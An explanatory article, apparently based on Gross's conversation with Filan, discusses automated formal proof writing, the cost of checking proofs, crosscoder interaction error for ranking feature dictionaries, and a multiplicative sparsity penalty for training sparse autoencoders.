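Writing the proofs might soon take less expert labour. The slides from Topos Institute list the automatic writing of formal proofs as an open problem and point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. Gross predicted in early 2025 that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in July that their systems had done so with proofs in ordinary language, and Harmonic reported the same result with proofs in Lean.

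Proofs about networks resemble proofs about software more than solutions to Olympiad problems, because they contain few surprising ideas but many cases and error terms. Gross told Filan that the best models of early 2025 already seemed able to write such proofs, at least when given similar examples, and that they could use a proof assistant's error messages to correct their mistakes. He thought the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering problems. There was less training data for proof assistants than for ordinary programming languages, and even a small error makes a proof invalid.

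Proof assistants can also be slow. In his doctoral research, Gross calculated that checking one proof would have taken more than 4,000 millennia, and he attributes such times almost entirely to the software rather than the difficulty of the proofs. This matters for compact proofs because they include the trace of C, a long numerical calculation. A practical system might use a proof assistant only to check Q, the general argument that C gives a valid bound, and run C as an ordinary program.

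Even so, the published work on compact proofs still includes a step done by hand. Gross described Q to Filan as a pen-and-paper argument that someone could formalise, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* calls the need to write proofs by hand the key bottleneck to scaling. An AI system that wins medals in mathematics might help, but winning them isn't evidence that it can find a useful bound for a language model.

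A proof that is easy to find may still take a lot of computation to check. If an AI system found the cubic proof for Max-of-K in a minute, checking it would still take about 2²⁵ operations. The brute-force proof is the easiest to find and takes the longest to check. Better search can find a short proof that people have missed, but it won't help if no short proof exists for the noise in a network.

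Automated provers could still make the scores fairer. If the organisers ran the same strong prover on every entry, a loose bound would be less likely to reflect an entrant's weak mathematics. But a strong enough prover might also find structure that the entrant had missed, and the entrant would get credit for it. The organisers could guard against this by first running the prover without any explanation, then scoring only how much the explanation improves the result.

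### Uses that don't need a complete proof

Some parts of the approach are usable now. Gross pointed out to Filan that even a crosscoder with no reconstruction error would leave out how its features interact. A benchmark that scores only reconstruction would still give this crosscoder a perfect score. The interaction error from the crosscoder proof measures what is missing in the MLP layers, so researchers can use it to rank feature dictionaries that otherwise look equally good.

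The interaction error is also quick to compute. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. The scores also show which pairs of features need further explanation. Ranking pairs by the similarity of their directions mostly finds near-duplicates, while the interaction error can also find features with different meanings that affect the same neurons.

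A fair ranking would have to compare dictionaries of the same size, with the same number of active features and about the same reconstruction error. If only one feature is active on each token, there are no interactions at all, however badly the dictionary describes the model. Researchers can also train a crosscoder to lower its interaction error, but a strong penalty makes it a worse substitute for the model. The ranking should therefore also report the model's loss with the reconstructed activations.

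Gross also told Filan that he wanted to see a dictionary's reconstruction error plotted against the length of the corresponding proof, where researchers usually plot it against sparsity. They could do this without completing any proof, because the formula for the crosscoder proof gives its length. In the earlier example of GPT-2 small with 10 billion tokens and 32,768 features, the proof was a little under half as long as the brute-force proof. Doubling the dictionary raises this to about 74% of the brute-force length, and doubling it again makes the proof about twice as long as brute force. The new plot would let researchers judge whether a larger dictionary reduces the error enough to justify the longer proof, which they can't judge from a plot against sparsity.

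The slides from Topos Institute also suggest changing how researchers train sparse autoencoders. The usual penalty adds up the strengths of the active features. The slides call this almost adequate if the rest of the network treats the features additively, but useless if it doesn't. They propose multiplying instead:

(1 + |u₁|) · (1 + |u₂|) · … · (1 + |uₙ|)

where uᵢ is the strength of feature i. With two features, this expands to 1 + |u₁| + |u₂| + |u₁u₂|, so it includes a term for the pair as well as for each feature. With more features it has a term for every possible combination, which matches the number of cases a prover might have to consider. One feature of strength 4 and two features of strength 2 get the same penalty of 4 under the usual rule. Under the proposed rule, the single feature gets 5 and the pair gets 9, so training would favour explanations with fewer parts to combine.
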